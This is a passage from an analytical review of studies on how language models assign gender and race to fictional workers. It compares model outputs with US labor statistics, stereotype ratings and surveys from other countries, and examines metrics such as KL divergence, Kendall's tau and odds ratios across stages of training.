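Researchers disagree about whether it is good or bad for a model to be close to people's beliefs. Chen and colleagues treat this closeness as evidence that models repeat stereotypes. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank study of four countries, treats it as alignment with the local population. Part of the reason is that the studies used answers to different questions. Chen and colleagues used ratings of how female or male an occupation seems, while Kazemi and colleagues asked who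 most often does the job in the respondent's country, which is closer to a question of fact.

### Prompts that leave the standard open

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the right standard depends on what kind of answer a prompt requires. Descriptive tests require facts, and normative tests require a value judgment. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as", leave open whether the output should show the world as it is or as it should be.

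A review of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring all differences between groups. One of the few exceptions was Kirk and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 with the US workforce. More than half of the benchmarks were correlation tests, and none tested whether a model knows which groups are underrepresented in which occupations.

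Wang and colleagues then wrote their own tests, including two about occupations. In one, the model must identify which racial group was overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020, which can be checked against employment statistics. In the other, it must answer whether more effort should go into increasing a group's representation among management analysts, and the correct answer depends on a value that the researchers chose and stated.

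The same distinction applies to gender. The question "What percentage of registered nurses in the US are women?" has a correct answer, 87.3 percent in the 2025 table. For the prompt "Write a story about a nurse", the correct share of women depends on what the story is for. The table would be a sensible reference for a training video showing a typical American hospital ward, while an even split might suit a school's careers brochure better. Wang and colleagues wrote no correlation tests because they consider them too underspecified for this purpose.

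### Normative and descriptive scores in four countries

Touileb and colleagues scored the same models against both an even split and official statistics. They used 314 occupations from the US table, 325 from the United Kingdom, 415 from Norway and 235 from France. The ten models were of an older type, such as Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, that fills in a hidden word. Each test sentence said that someone had a certain occupation, with the word for the person hidden.

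The scoring had three steps:

- For each sentence, the model gave a probability to each of 28 gendered words or phrases, such as "she", "the uncle" and "the daughters".
- The researchers averaged these over the words for each gender and over six ways of saying that someone has a job. This gave a female and a male share for each occupation.
- They classed an occupation as female if its female share was above 55 percent, male if its male share was above 55 percent, and balanced otherwise.

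The normative score is the percentage of occupations that the model treats as balanced. The descriptive score is the percentage that it puts in the same class as the official statistics. The last three columns below break down the descriptive score by class in the official statistics. All figures are percentages of all the occupations on a country's list.

| Model | Country | Normative | Descriptive | Female jobs correct | Male jobs correct | Balanced jobs correct |
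|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | US | 17.3 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| BERT large | US | 12.5 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa base | US | 0.2 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERT large | UK | 13.7 | 40.4 | 31.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| RoBERTa large | UK | 0.0 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NorBERT | Norway | 16.2 | 39.3 | 22.3 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| NB-BERT large | Norway | 11.4 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
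| CamemBERT | France | 10.5 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 0.0 |
| BARThez | France | 6.5 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |

The last three columns cast doubt on Touileb and colleagues' conclusion that most models reflect the workforce to a certain extent. RoBERTa got every male-dominated job wrong in both countries and treated almost no jobs as balanced, so it must have classed nearly every job as female. A program that always answered "female" would apparently score 42.8 on the US list. BERT base scored only half a point higher than that, and BERT large six points higher.

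This baseline also explains why BERT large seems to fit the US better than the UK, scoring 48.9 against 40.4. Always answering "female" would score 42.8 in the US and 34.6 in the UK, so the model beats that baseline by about six points in both countries. Touileb and colleagues advise comparing models within a country, because the lists of occupations differ.

The French models showed the opposite pattern and were right only about male-dominated jobs. French often has separate job titles for women and men, and the researchers matched the title in each sentence to the gender of the hidden word. The title could therefore reveal the answer, so the French and English scores may not measure quite the same thing.

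No model could do well on both scores. A model that copied the workforce perfectly would have a descriptive score of 100, but its normative score would equal only the percentage of jobs that are actually balanced. The models Touileb and colleagues tested did poorly on both.

### Measuring distance with Kullback-Leibler divergence

*Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) compared five OpenAI models with the workforce, people's ratings and an even split, keeping the percentages instead of sorting jobs into classes. The dataset had 316 occupations from the US table for 2023 and 404 from ratings that Kennison and Trofe published in 2003, on a scale from 1 (mostly female) to 7 (mostly male).

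A typical test sentence was "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets." The model had to classify the subject as male or female in one word, and Bas recorded the probability it gave each answer, as Döll and colleagues recommend.

Bas measured the distance from each reference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

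D(P‖Q) = P(woman) × ln[P(woman) ÷ Q(woman)] + P(man) × ln[P(man) ÷ Q(man)]

P is the model's distribution, Q is the reference and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. For a model that gives a 97 percent probability to a female nurse, the comparison with the 2025 table is:

0.97 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.873) + 0.03 × ln(0.03 ÷ 0.127) = 0.102 − 0.043 = 0.059

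Compared with an even split, the same model has a divergence of 0.558, so it is much closer to the workforce. The measure is not symmetrical, however. Some researchers put the reference first and the model second, which gives a different number:

| Model's share of women among nurses (percent) | Model first, as in Bas | Reference first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.407 | 0.313 |
| 87.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 97 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
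| 100 | 0.136 | Infinite |

In the last row, the model never produces a male nurse. With the reference first, the formula includes 0.127 × ln(0.127 ÷ 0), which is infinite. With the model first, the term for men is 0 × ln(0 ÷ 0.127), which counts as zero by convention, so the result is only 0.136.

Models often give every invented worker in an occupation the same gender. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports that models from DeepSeek and Mistral did this for the typical occupation. If KL divergence is computed with the reference first, one such occupation makes the average over all occupations infinite.

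A zero can also occur by chance. If a model makes 3 percent of its nurses men, a sample of 75 stories about nurses will contain no men about one time in ten. The usual remedy is to add a small number to each count, but the divergence then depends on the number chosen. For 75 female nurses and no male ones, adding half a story to each count gives a divergence of 0.26, while adding a whole story gives 0.18.

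The Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2025 lists 0.0 percent women in a few occupations, including brickmasons. In the direction that Bas used, the divergence would be infinite for a model that gave any probability to a female brickmason. Bas does not explain how the study would treat such a row. Dropping the row or replacing 0.0 with a small number would work, if the paper reports the choice.

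All five models were closer to the labor statistics than to the ratings, and farthest from the even split. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to the statistics, and GPT-4o was closest to the ratings and the even split. The divergence from the even split was 1.9 times the divergence from the statistics for GPT-4o and 4.2 times for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The three distances are not fully comparable, though. The divergence from an even split cannot exceed 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, while a model that made every nurse a man would diverge from the table by 2.06. The statistics and the ratings also cover different lists of jobs, so a model could be closer to one of them only because of which jobs it includes.

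Some test sentences also covered only part of a row. The row for models, demonstrators and product promoters became "Model showcases clothing and accessories", which many people would associate with women more strongly than they would the whole row.

Bas favors neither an even split nor a match to workforce statistics. An even split promotes equality in theory but may be untruthful, while matching the statistics is realistic but could perpetuate stereotypes.

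### Agreement in level and agreement in order

Chen and colleagues used the same ratings and the 2023 table, but had ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B, write the opening of a story whose main character has a given occupation. Each model wrote 7,950 stories, 75 for each of 106 occupations. A program inferred the character's gender from the name, and its labels matched the researchers' in 98.8 percent of a sample of 3,000 stories.

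They converted each rating to a percentage:

male association = (rating − 1) ÷ 6 × 100

A rating of 4 becomes 50 percent male and a rating of 2 becomes about 17 percent male. The conversion assumes that people who rate an occupation at 2 believe that about 83 percent of its workers are women, although they were never asked for a percentage.

Chen and colleagues then asked two separate questions. One was whether the models produce too many women overall, which is agreement in level. The other was whether they rank the occupations from most male to most female in the same way as the reference, which is agreement in order. Two invented models show how far these can come apart:

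| Row of the 2025 table | Workforce (percent women) | Model with too many women | Model with the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 3.1 | 35 | 42.9 |
| Lawyers | 42.9 | 75 | 3.1 |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 79.2 | 90 | 87.3 |
| Registered nurses | 87.3 | 99 | 79.2 |
| Average gap (points) | | +21.6 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0.33 |

The model with the wrong order has exactly the right average but gives carpenters a far higher female share than lawyers. A study that reported only the average gap would find no bias.

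The real models resembled the first column of invented figures more than the second. Their stories typically had women as main characters between 65 and more than 80 percent of the time. In 35 of the 106 occupations, women were at least 80 percent of the characters across the ten models, while men reached that level in only five. These are the results for six of the models, with the gaps expressed as the average surplus of women:

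| Model | Surplus over the table (points) | Surplus over the ratings (points) | Tau with the table | Tau with the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.0 | 19.4 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0 | 25.4 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 | 24.4 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.5 | 22.9 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 | 24.9 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 29.2 | 34.6 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

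Every model's average is 5.4 points closer to the table's than to the ratings'. The margin is the same for every model because it depends only on the two standards, and the ratings are on average 5.4 points more male than the table.

All ten models rank occupations more like the stereotype ratings do than like the workforce figures do. Kendall's tau is 0.03 to 0.12 higher for the ratings, and 0.08 higher on average, so the models agree with the ratings on about four more pairs of occupations in every hundred. Kotek and colleagues found a similar lead for the ratings in sentences with "he".

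The evidence for this lead is modest. With 106 occupations, a single tau has a standard error of about 0.04, and the ten models are not independent tests because they were trained on similar text. The ratings also have an advantage largely unrelated to stereotypes, because people rated the same everyday words that appear in the prompts. The table's shares contain sampling error and come from rows that only approximately match those words, both of which lower their agreement with any model.

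Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the surplus of women. For contrast, they tested GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training, and 82 percent of its main characters were men. That fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL is also smaller than most of the newer models and learned from older text, so comparing it with GPT-4o cannot show which of these differences matters.

At first sight Bas and Chen and colleagues contradict each other, since Bas found models closer to the statistics and Chen and colleagues found them closer to the ratings. The two results can both be true because the divergence depends on how extreme the percentages are, while tau depends only on their order. Here is an invented case with three jobs:

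| | Model (percent women) | Table (percent women) | Ratings (percent women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| Job B | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Job C | 95 | 90 | 70 |
| Average divergence from the model | | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Kendall's tau with the model | | 0.33 | 1 |

The model ranks the jobs exactly as people do, yet its divergence from their ratings is eight times as large as its divergence from the table. Average ratings tend to avoid the ends of the scale, because a few people choose the middle even for carpenters. Models that give confident answers will therefore be closer to the table, where many jobs are above 90 or below 10 percent women. Researchers who report that a model "matches the workforce better than stereotypes" need to specify whether they mean the level of the shares, their order or how extreme they are.

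### What a US table can say about users elsewhere

People in many countries use the same models, but the table describes only workers in the United States. Kazemi and colleagues collected local references by surveying 695 adults recruited through Facebook advertisements (260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the US). Respondents rated who most often performs each of 22 roles in their country, on a scale from "almost always men" to "almost always women". Twelve of the roles were occupations and ten were household activities, such as caring for the elderly.

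For the occupations, the researchers checked the answers against official statistics in the two countries that had comparable data. The intervals treat the occupations as a random sample:

| Survey answers compared with | Occupations | Correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US table | 12 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Indian labor force survey, all | 12 | 0.42 | −0.20 to 0.80 |
| Indian labor force survey, formal sector only | 5 | 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.99 |

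The US result suggests that even 30 people can rank familiar jobs in much the same order as the table, but it doesn't suggest that they would get the percentages right.

For India, Kazemi and colleagues attribute the weak agreement between official statistics and people's beliefs to informal work, such as subsistence farming, where official surveys often miss women. If they are right, the official figures are the worse reference for those jobs. But the respondents, who were younger, more urban and better educated than the population, could also be wrong, so neither source is an obvious ground truth where the two disagree.

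The survey shows that some US stereotypes don't hold in India. Respondents in the US saw both secretaries and hairdressers as strongly female, while those in India saw secretaries as mostly male and hairdressers as close to neutral. An Indian user would probably find a story about a male secretary ordinary, but it would count as unusual against the US table, where 91.9 percent of secretaries and administrative assistants are women.

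Averaging over countries does not solve this. Suppose half of a model's users are in the US and half are in a country where 40 percent of secretaries are women. The average is 66 percent, and a model that matched it for everyone would be 26 points off in both countries.

Kazemi and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. They first put the survey question to each model, and then asked it to write scripts and other media about a person in the same role. When asked directly, the five general-purpose models agreed well with the local surveys, with an average correlation of 0.81. In the media, the correlation across all eight fell by about 0.23 and the characters became more male. The next table gives the male share for each country and language:

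| Country | Prompt language | Male share when asked (percent) | Male share in media (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Hindi | 50.5 | 84.4 |
| India | English | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| Nigeria | Yoruba | 39.1 | 71.9 |
| Nigeria | Hausa | 40.8 | 50.3 |
| Nigeria | English | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| Kenya | Swahili | 46.6 | 62.4 |
| Kenya | English | 44.9 | 51.3 |
| US | English | 41.1 | 51.3 |

The researchers converted the answers to percentages by assuming, for example, that "most often men" means 75 percent, and they counted media without a clear gender as half male. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the shifts in Hindi and Yoruba are too large for these assumptions to matter much.

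The English results are less certain. The male share in the media is 51.3 percent for all four nationalities, which is unlikely if the researchers calculated each one separately. Either naming the nationality made no difference to the models or the breakdown contains an error.

Kazemi and colleagues think the models learned the male skew from film and television, where about three-quarters of characters are men. Grammar may add to the skew in Hindi, because the prompt uses a grammatically masculine word for "person". But grammar cannot be the whole explanation, because the shift is almost as large in Yoruba, which has no grammatical gender. One of the adapted models, UlizaLlama3, shifted toward women instead. Its developers had trained it on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers.

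The skew seems to contradict the surplus of women that Chen and colleagues found, but the studies used different methods. Chen and colleagues used English prompts that named no country, asked only about occupations and inferred gender from names. Kazemi and colleagues named a nationality, included household activities and had another model judge the character's gender from the text. A researcher who tested only English prompts against the US table could find too many women in a model that writes mostly male characters when users prompt it in Hindi.

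The researchers also tried instructions that correspond to two of the standards. When told to include a balanced mix of genders, most of the models overshot toward women, and GPT-5.1's correlation with the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Telling the models to match the country's actual demographics did not reliably improve the results. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the choice of target is a value judgment for the companies that deploy the models, policymakers and affected communities.

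Kalhor and Bahrak found a similar mismatch with Persian prompts. They asked four models to name people in 66 academic fields, and the names were heavily male in most of them. In engineering, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced no female names. They report that women make up about 70 percent of engineering and science graduates in Iran, so they suspect that the models repeat Western stereotypes.

This comparison is imperfect because women can graduate in engineering without getting jobs in it. But the US table would be an even worse reference. In the US, 20.3 percent of software developers are women, so a model that gave Iranian engineers male names four times out of five would look accurate against it.

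## Fictional workers written by recent models

Chen and colleagues suspected that post-training had caused the surplus of women in their stories, but GPT-2 XL was the only model they tested that had not been post-trained. Gadhia and colleagues have since tested one open model at four points in its training. *Generating the Modal Worker* covers four commercial models and adds race to the comparison with the table.

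### Personas from four commercial models

For *Generating the Modal Worker*, researchers at Santa Clara University asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 occupations "in the United States". Each profile had seven labeled fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The researchers took gender and ethnicity directly from these fields rather than inferring them from a story. They made each request separately so that a model could not adjust one profile to balance earlier ones. They then compared the results with the 2023 table.

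The paper reports over 1.5 million profiles. The method it describes (10,000 per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 from DeepSeek) would produce 1.27 million, but either number is far more than needed to estimate the percentages.

Most of the models usually gave workers in the same occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 did so for 99 percent of workers and Gemini for 89 percent. The average entropy of gender within an occupation was between 0.15 and 0.45 bits, compared with 0.66 in the workforce. When a model always gives the same answer, 10,000 profiles provide little more information about it than ten would.

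An average gap of zero can hide large errors. For example, if five occupations are each 20 percent women, a model that makes every worker a man in four of them and every worker a woman in the fifth has an average gap of zero.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender among the fictional workers was the opposite of the real workforce's. In 20 of those 27, the models wrote mostly women in a mostly male job. Women were 23 percent of chefs in the table, but the four models made 59 to 100 percent of their chefs women. Gemini made 85 percent of its software developers and 78 percent of its engineers women, compared with 20 and 15 percent in the table.

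Women were most overrepresented in professional jobs such as engineer, software developer, author and biologist, and men in manual jobs such as truck driver, construction worker and electrician. Men's overrepresentation was much smaller because these manual jobs are already almost entirely male. Only 3.5 percent of electricians are women in the 2025 table, so a model that never writes a female electrician is off by 3.5 points, while Gemini's share of women among engineers was 63 points too high.

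### Why the paper gives two answers about women

The text of *Generating the Modal Worker* describes women as modestly overrepresented on average. Its main regression puts them 6.1 points too low. The regression works with odds, which are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. A share of 75 percent women means odds of 3, and 20 percent means odds of 0.25. The fitted line is:

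ln(odds of a woman in the model's profiles) = α + β × (women's share in the workforce − 0.36)

The 0.36 is the share of women in the median occupation on the list. α therefore gives the model's level at that point, and β shows how fast its share of women rises from one occupation to the next. Putting the published values of α and β into the formula gives these shares:

| Women in the workforce (percent) | Four models pooled | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 |
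|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 30 | 16 | 26 | 21 |
| 40 | 42 | 61 | 34 |
| 50 | 73 | 88 | 51 |
| 60 | 91 | 97 | 67 |

The pooled curve understates women's share of occupations that are less than about 39 percent women and overstates it for the rest, so it exaggerates the imbalance in both directions. GPT-4's curve is just as steep but higher. Gemini's stays within about ten percentage points of women's actual share of the workforce in each occupation.

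At the median occupation, GPT-4 is 10.7 points above the workforce, DeepSeek 9.1 and Mistral 6.9, while Gemini is 7.6 points below. Oddly, the pooled figure for the four models is −6.1. This is probably because the researchers used a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations with unusual results, such as Gemini's female engineers and software developers. In the ordinary regressions in the paper's appendix, all four models are above the workforce at the median occupation, by between 1 and 11 points.

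The significance tests for these shifts compare the model's share with 50 percent rather than the workforce's 36 percent, so they don't show whether the model differs significantly from the workforce. When the ordinary regressions are tested against 36 percent, no model is significantly above the workforce at the 95 percent level, though GPT-4 comes close. With only 41 occupations, there is much stronger evidence that the models exaggerate differences between jobs than that they overrepresent women in general.

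### Larger distortions by race

The gaps for race were larger. Averaged over occupations and models, the share of White workers was about 31 percentage points below the table's figure and the Black share 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers, by roughly 48 points. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points.

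Part of the shortfall of White workers in the models' profiles comes from how workers are categorized. The table counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so one worker can appear in both the White and the Hispanic columns. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational employment by race and ethnicity, 2011* (2012), 93 percent of Hispanic people were White. The models could also give a profile several labels, but did so less than 1 percent of the time.

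The table's White and Hispanic columns overlap, which makes a large difference for maids and housekeeping cleaners. In the 2025 table, 74.7 percent of them are White and 49.8 percent are Hispanic. If 93 percent of the Hispanic cleaners are White, 46.3 percent of all cleaners are in both columns and only 28.4 percent are White and not Hispanic. A model that gives each worker one label and makes every cleaner Hispanic would be 75 points short of the White column, but only 28 points short of the non-Hispanic White share, which is the share a single label can represent.

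The same effect appears in the averages. If both the table and the models put each worker in exactly one of the four groups, the gaps would add up to zero, but they add up to −11. Since most of the overlap is between White and Hispanic, a fairer figure for the White deficit is probably about 20 points. The researchers use the overlap to show that models leave out people with more than one label, but they do not adjust the White gap for it.

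The regression estimates that Black workers made up about 0.3 percent of the models' profiles in the median occupation, compared with about 11 percent of the workforce. The exceptions were a few jobs in GPT-4's profiles, such as security guard and bus driver. Overlap between the Hispanic and Black categories cannot explain the shortage, because only 3 percent of Hispanic people were Black.

These results come from a single prompt at each model's default settings, and providers have since retired some of the versions. Wording the prompt differently might well change the shares, as it did for Döll and colleagues.

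### One model at four stages of training

A commercial model reaches researchers only after post-training, so they cannot tell which stage produced a pattern. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, because the institute publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. Gadhia and colleagues used the version with 7 billion parameters at four stages:

- the base model, which has only learned to predict text
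- after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers
- after direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers
- after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check

At each stage the model wrote stories of up to 300 words about a worker in one of 15 jobs. The prompt gave the job and whether the worker had been to university, and the model had to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. Two levels of education, four temperatures and 20 stories per combination gave 15 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 9,600 stories.

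The researchers inferred each worker's gender from the story by asking another language model, FLAN-T5-xl, whether the worker was male, female or of unstated gender. They took the answer it rated most probable. Counting pronouns would have missed many cases, since about 16 percent of a comparison set were first-person stories with no gendered pronouns.

The researchers checked this method on another 9,600 stories whose prompts had specified the worker's gender. The classifier chose the specified gender in 90.5 percent of them, found no gender in 4.0 percent, and chose the wrong one in 5.5 percent. If it misreads women and men equally often, its mistakes pull every share toward 50 percent. A job with 20 percent women would come out at about 23 percent, and one with 87.3 percent at about 83 percent. These errors are too small to matter for the main results, but the paper gives one agreement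 rate for all four stages, so a difference in accuracy between stages could go unnoticed.

### From odds ratios to percentages

Gadhia and colleagues report the effect of each training stage as an odds ratio, the odds of a female character at that stage divided by the odds in the base model. The ratio was 2.31 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 after preference optimization and 3.14 after reinforcement learning.

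An odds ratio of 2.31 does not mean 2.31 times as many women. Suppose the base model makes half of the workers in a job women. The odds are 1, fine-tuning raises them to 2.31, and the share becomes 2.31 ÷ (1 + 2.31) = 69.8 percent, an increase of about 20 points. The effect in points is smaller for jobs near either end:

| Share of women in the base model (percent) | After fine-tuning (2.31) | After preference optimization (2.77) | After reinforcement learning (3.14) |
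|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 44.0 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| 80 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 92.6 |

The 95 percent intervals are 1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62. All three are well above 1, so each later stage produced more female characters than the base model. But the intervals overlap heavily, which makes the steady rise from one stage to the next much less certain.

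Fine-tuning accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total shift on the regression's logarithmic scale, but it is also the only step at which the prompt changed. The base model cannot follow instructions, so it received a first-person description to continue, starting with "The carpenter is", while the other three models received an instruction to write a story. Some of the 2.31 may therefore reflect the change of prompt. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning used the same prompt as fine-tuning, so a change of prompt does not explain the smaller rise after fine-tuning.

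Education affected the sex of the characters almost as much as fine-tuning did. The odds of a female character were 2.03 times as high when the worker had been to university, which would raise a 50 percent share to 67 percent. A different mix of prompts with and without a degree would therefore have changed the model's shares but not the table's.

### A surplus that began before post-training

The base model already wrote a higher share of women than the 2025 table shows for nearly all of the 84 jobs from which the researchers chose their 15. Post-training widened the gap for most of the 15, but not for the most heavily male jobs. This only partly supports Chen and colleagues' explanation, because in this model the surplus existed before post-training.

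The paper shows each job's share only in a chart, but it also prints odds ratios that compare the jobs with "artist", averaged over the four stages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts artists at 59.9 percent women in 2025, so the same ratios can be calculated for the workforce:

| Job | Women in the workforce (percent) | Odds relative to artists, workforce | Odds relative to artists, stories |
|---|---|---|---|
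| Secretary | 91.9 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Author | 66.8 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| Doctor | 41.7 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| Engineer | 19.3 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Programmer | 18.5 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Gardener | 7.9 | 0.057 | 0.89 |
| Carpenter | 3.1 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Mechanic | 1.8 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

Relative to artists, the odds for secretaries, programmers and mechanics are nearly the same in the stories as in the workforce. The odds for gardeners are about 15 times too high. Some of that gap may come from matching them to the table's row for landscaping and groundskeeping workers, since readers may not picture a story's gardener on a mowing crew. Across all 15 jobs, Kendall's tau between the two sets of ratios is 0.66, so the model gets the order of the jobs roughly right, though its level is too high.

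Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the base model's occupational stereotypes persist through post-training. The evidence is that carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. Their regression can't test this conclusion directly, since it assumes that each stage of post-training multiplies the odds of a worker being a woman by the same amount in every job.

Fine-tuning also changed how varied the stories were, which a share does not measure. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, stories about men became more varied in content by 0.99 standard deviations, and stories about women by only 0.27. After the later two stages, the stories about women were no more varied than the base model's.

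### The search for a cause

The shift could come from the fine-tuning data, a collection of about 2.1 million instructions with example answers. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words in it, such as "she", "mother" and "queen", and 2,239,724 male words, a female surplus of 7.7 percent. If the model had reproduced that balance, the odds ratio would have been about 1.08, and a job with 50 percent women would have moved to 51.9 percent instead of 69.8 percent.

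They also used a classifier to label the gender of workers in the data wherever one of the 15 jobs appeared. Most of the jobs leaned male, with caregiving and secretarial work as the main exceptions. Based on this, fine-tuning should have produced fewer women, but it produced more.

The search was incomplete, though. According to the paper's appendix, the classifier read the user's side of each exchange, but fine-tuning teaches a model to write the answers. If the answers included stories with many female doctors and engineers, the search would have missed them. The researchers also did not count words in the preference pairs, and those pairs could have contributed to the rise after fine-tuning.

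OLMo 3 7B is a small model, and the result may not carry over to larger or commercial ones. The researchers chose the 15 jobs partly from earlier runs of the base model, and none of the three patterns they looked for was a mostly female job whose workers the model wrote as men. This could have inflated the surplus of women, although the surplus also appears in the 84 candidate jobs. The reference table has only two genders, so the regression left out stories in which the classifier found neither. The researchers treat the table as a point of reference, not a target for the model.

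### An earlier OLMo model

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, asked the same question about the first OLMo 7B, and could compare its output with its public training corpus, Dolma. They took up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones.

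They then collected over 3 million responses from three versions: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, called Instruct. A response counted as female or male only if all its gendered words were of one gender, so a story about a nurse and her husband was not counted. The table below shows the share of women in the responses minus their share in the training text, in percentage points.

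| Group of occupations | Base | Fine-tuned | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Computer and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average given in the paper | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

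A simple average over all 22 groups gives −7.3, +12.7 and +33.2, so the paper must have calculated its averages differently, but the direction is the same in both. As in the commercial models' personas, most of the added women were in professional jobs and few were in manual ones.

Compared with the Bureau's 2023 figures, the base model wrote too few women in most occupations, the fine-tuned model came closer, and Instruct wrote too many. For architects, drafters and engineers, the paper's scores imply that women made up about 19 percent of workers in the training text, 12 percent in the base model's output and 70 percent in Instruct's. In the 2025 table, women make up 19.3 percent of workers across all architecture and engineering occupations.

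Thaler and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data had this effect because the data, with 61 percent male words and 39 percent female, were more balanced than the training text. That could explain a move toward an even split, but not a move past it. For Instruct, they point to the preference data, where the preferred answers were less skewed toward men than the rejected ones (an average imbalance of 12.8 percent against 20.4). Training a model to favor the less skewed answers could push it further toward women than those answers go themselves. They did not test this by retraining a model without those pairs.

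Post-training raised the share of women in both generations of OLMo. The first OLMo began with fewer women than the table and moved closer to it before overshooting, while OLMo 3 began with too many and moved further away. The two base models may differ less than these results suggest, because Thaler and colleagues prompted theirs with short fragments such as "The nurse went to", while Gadhia and colleagues used a paragraph that mentioned gender as a detail to fill in. Both studies also changed the prompt between the base model and the later versions. Giving every version the same opening to complete would separate the effect of training from that of the wording.
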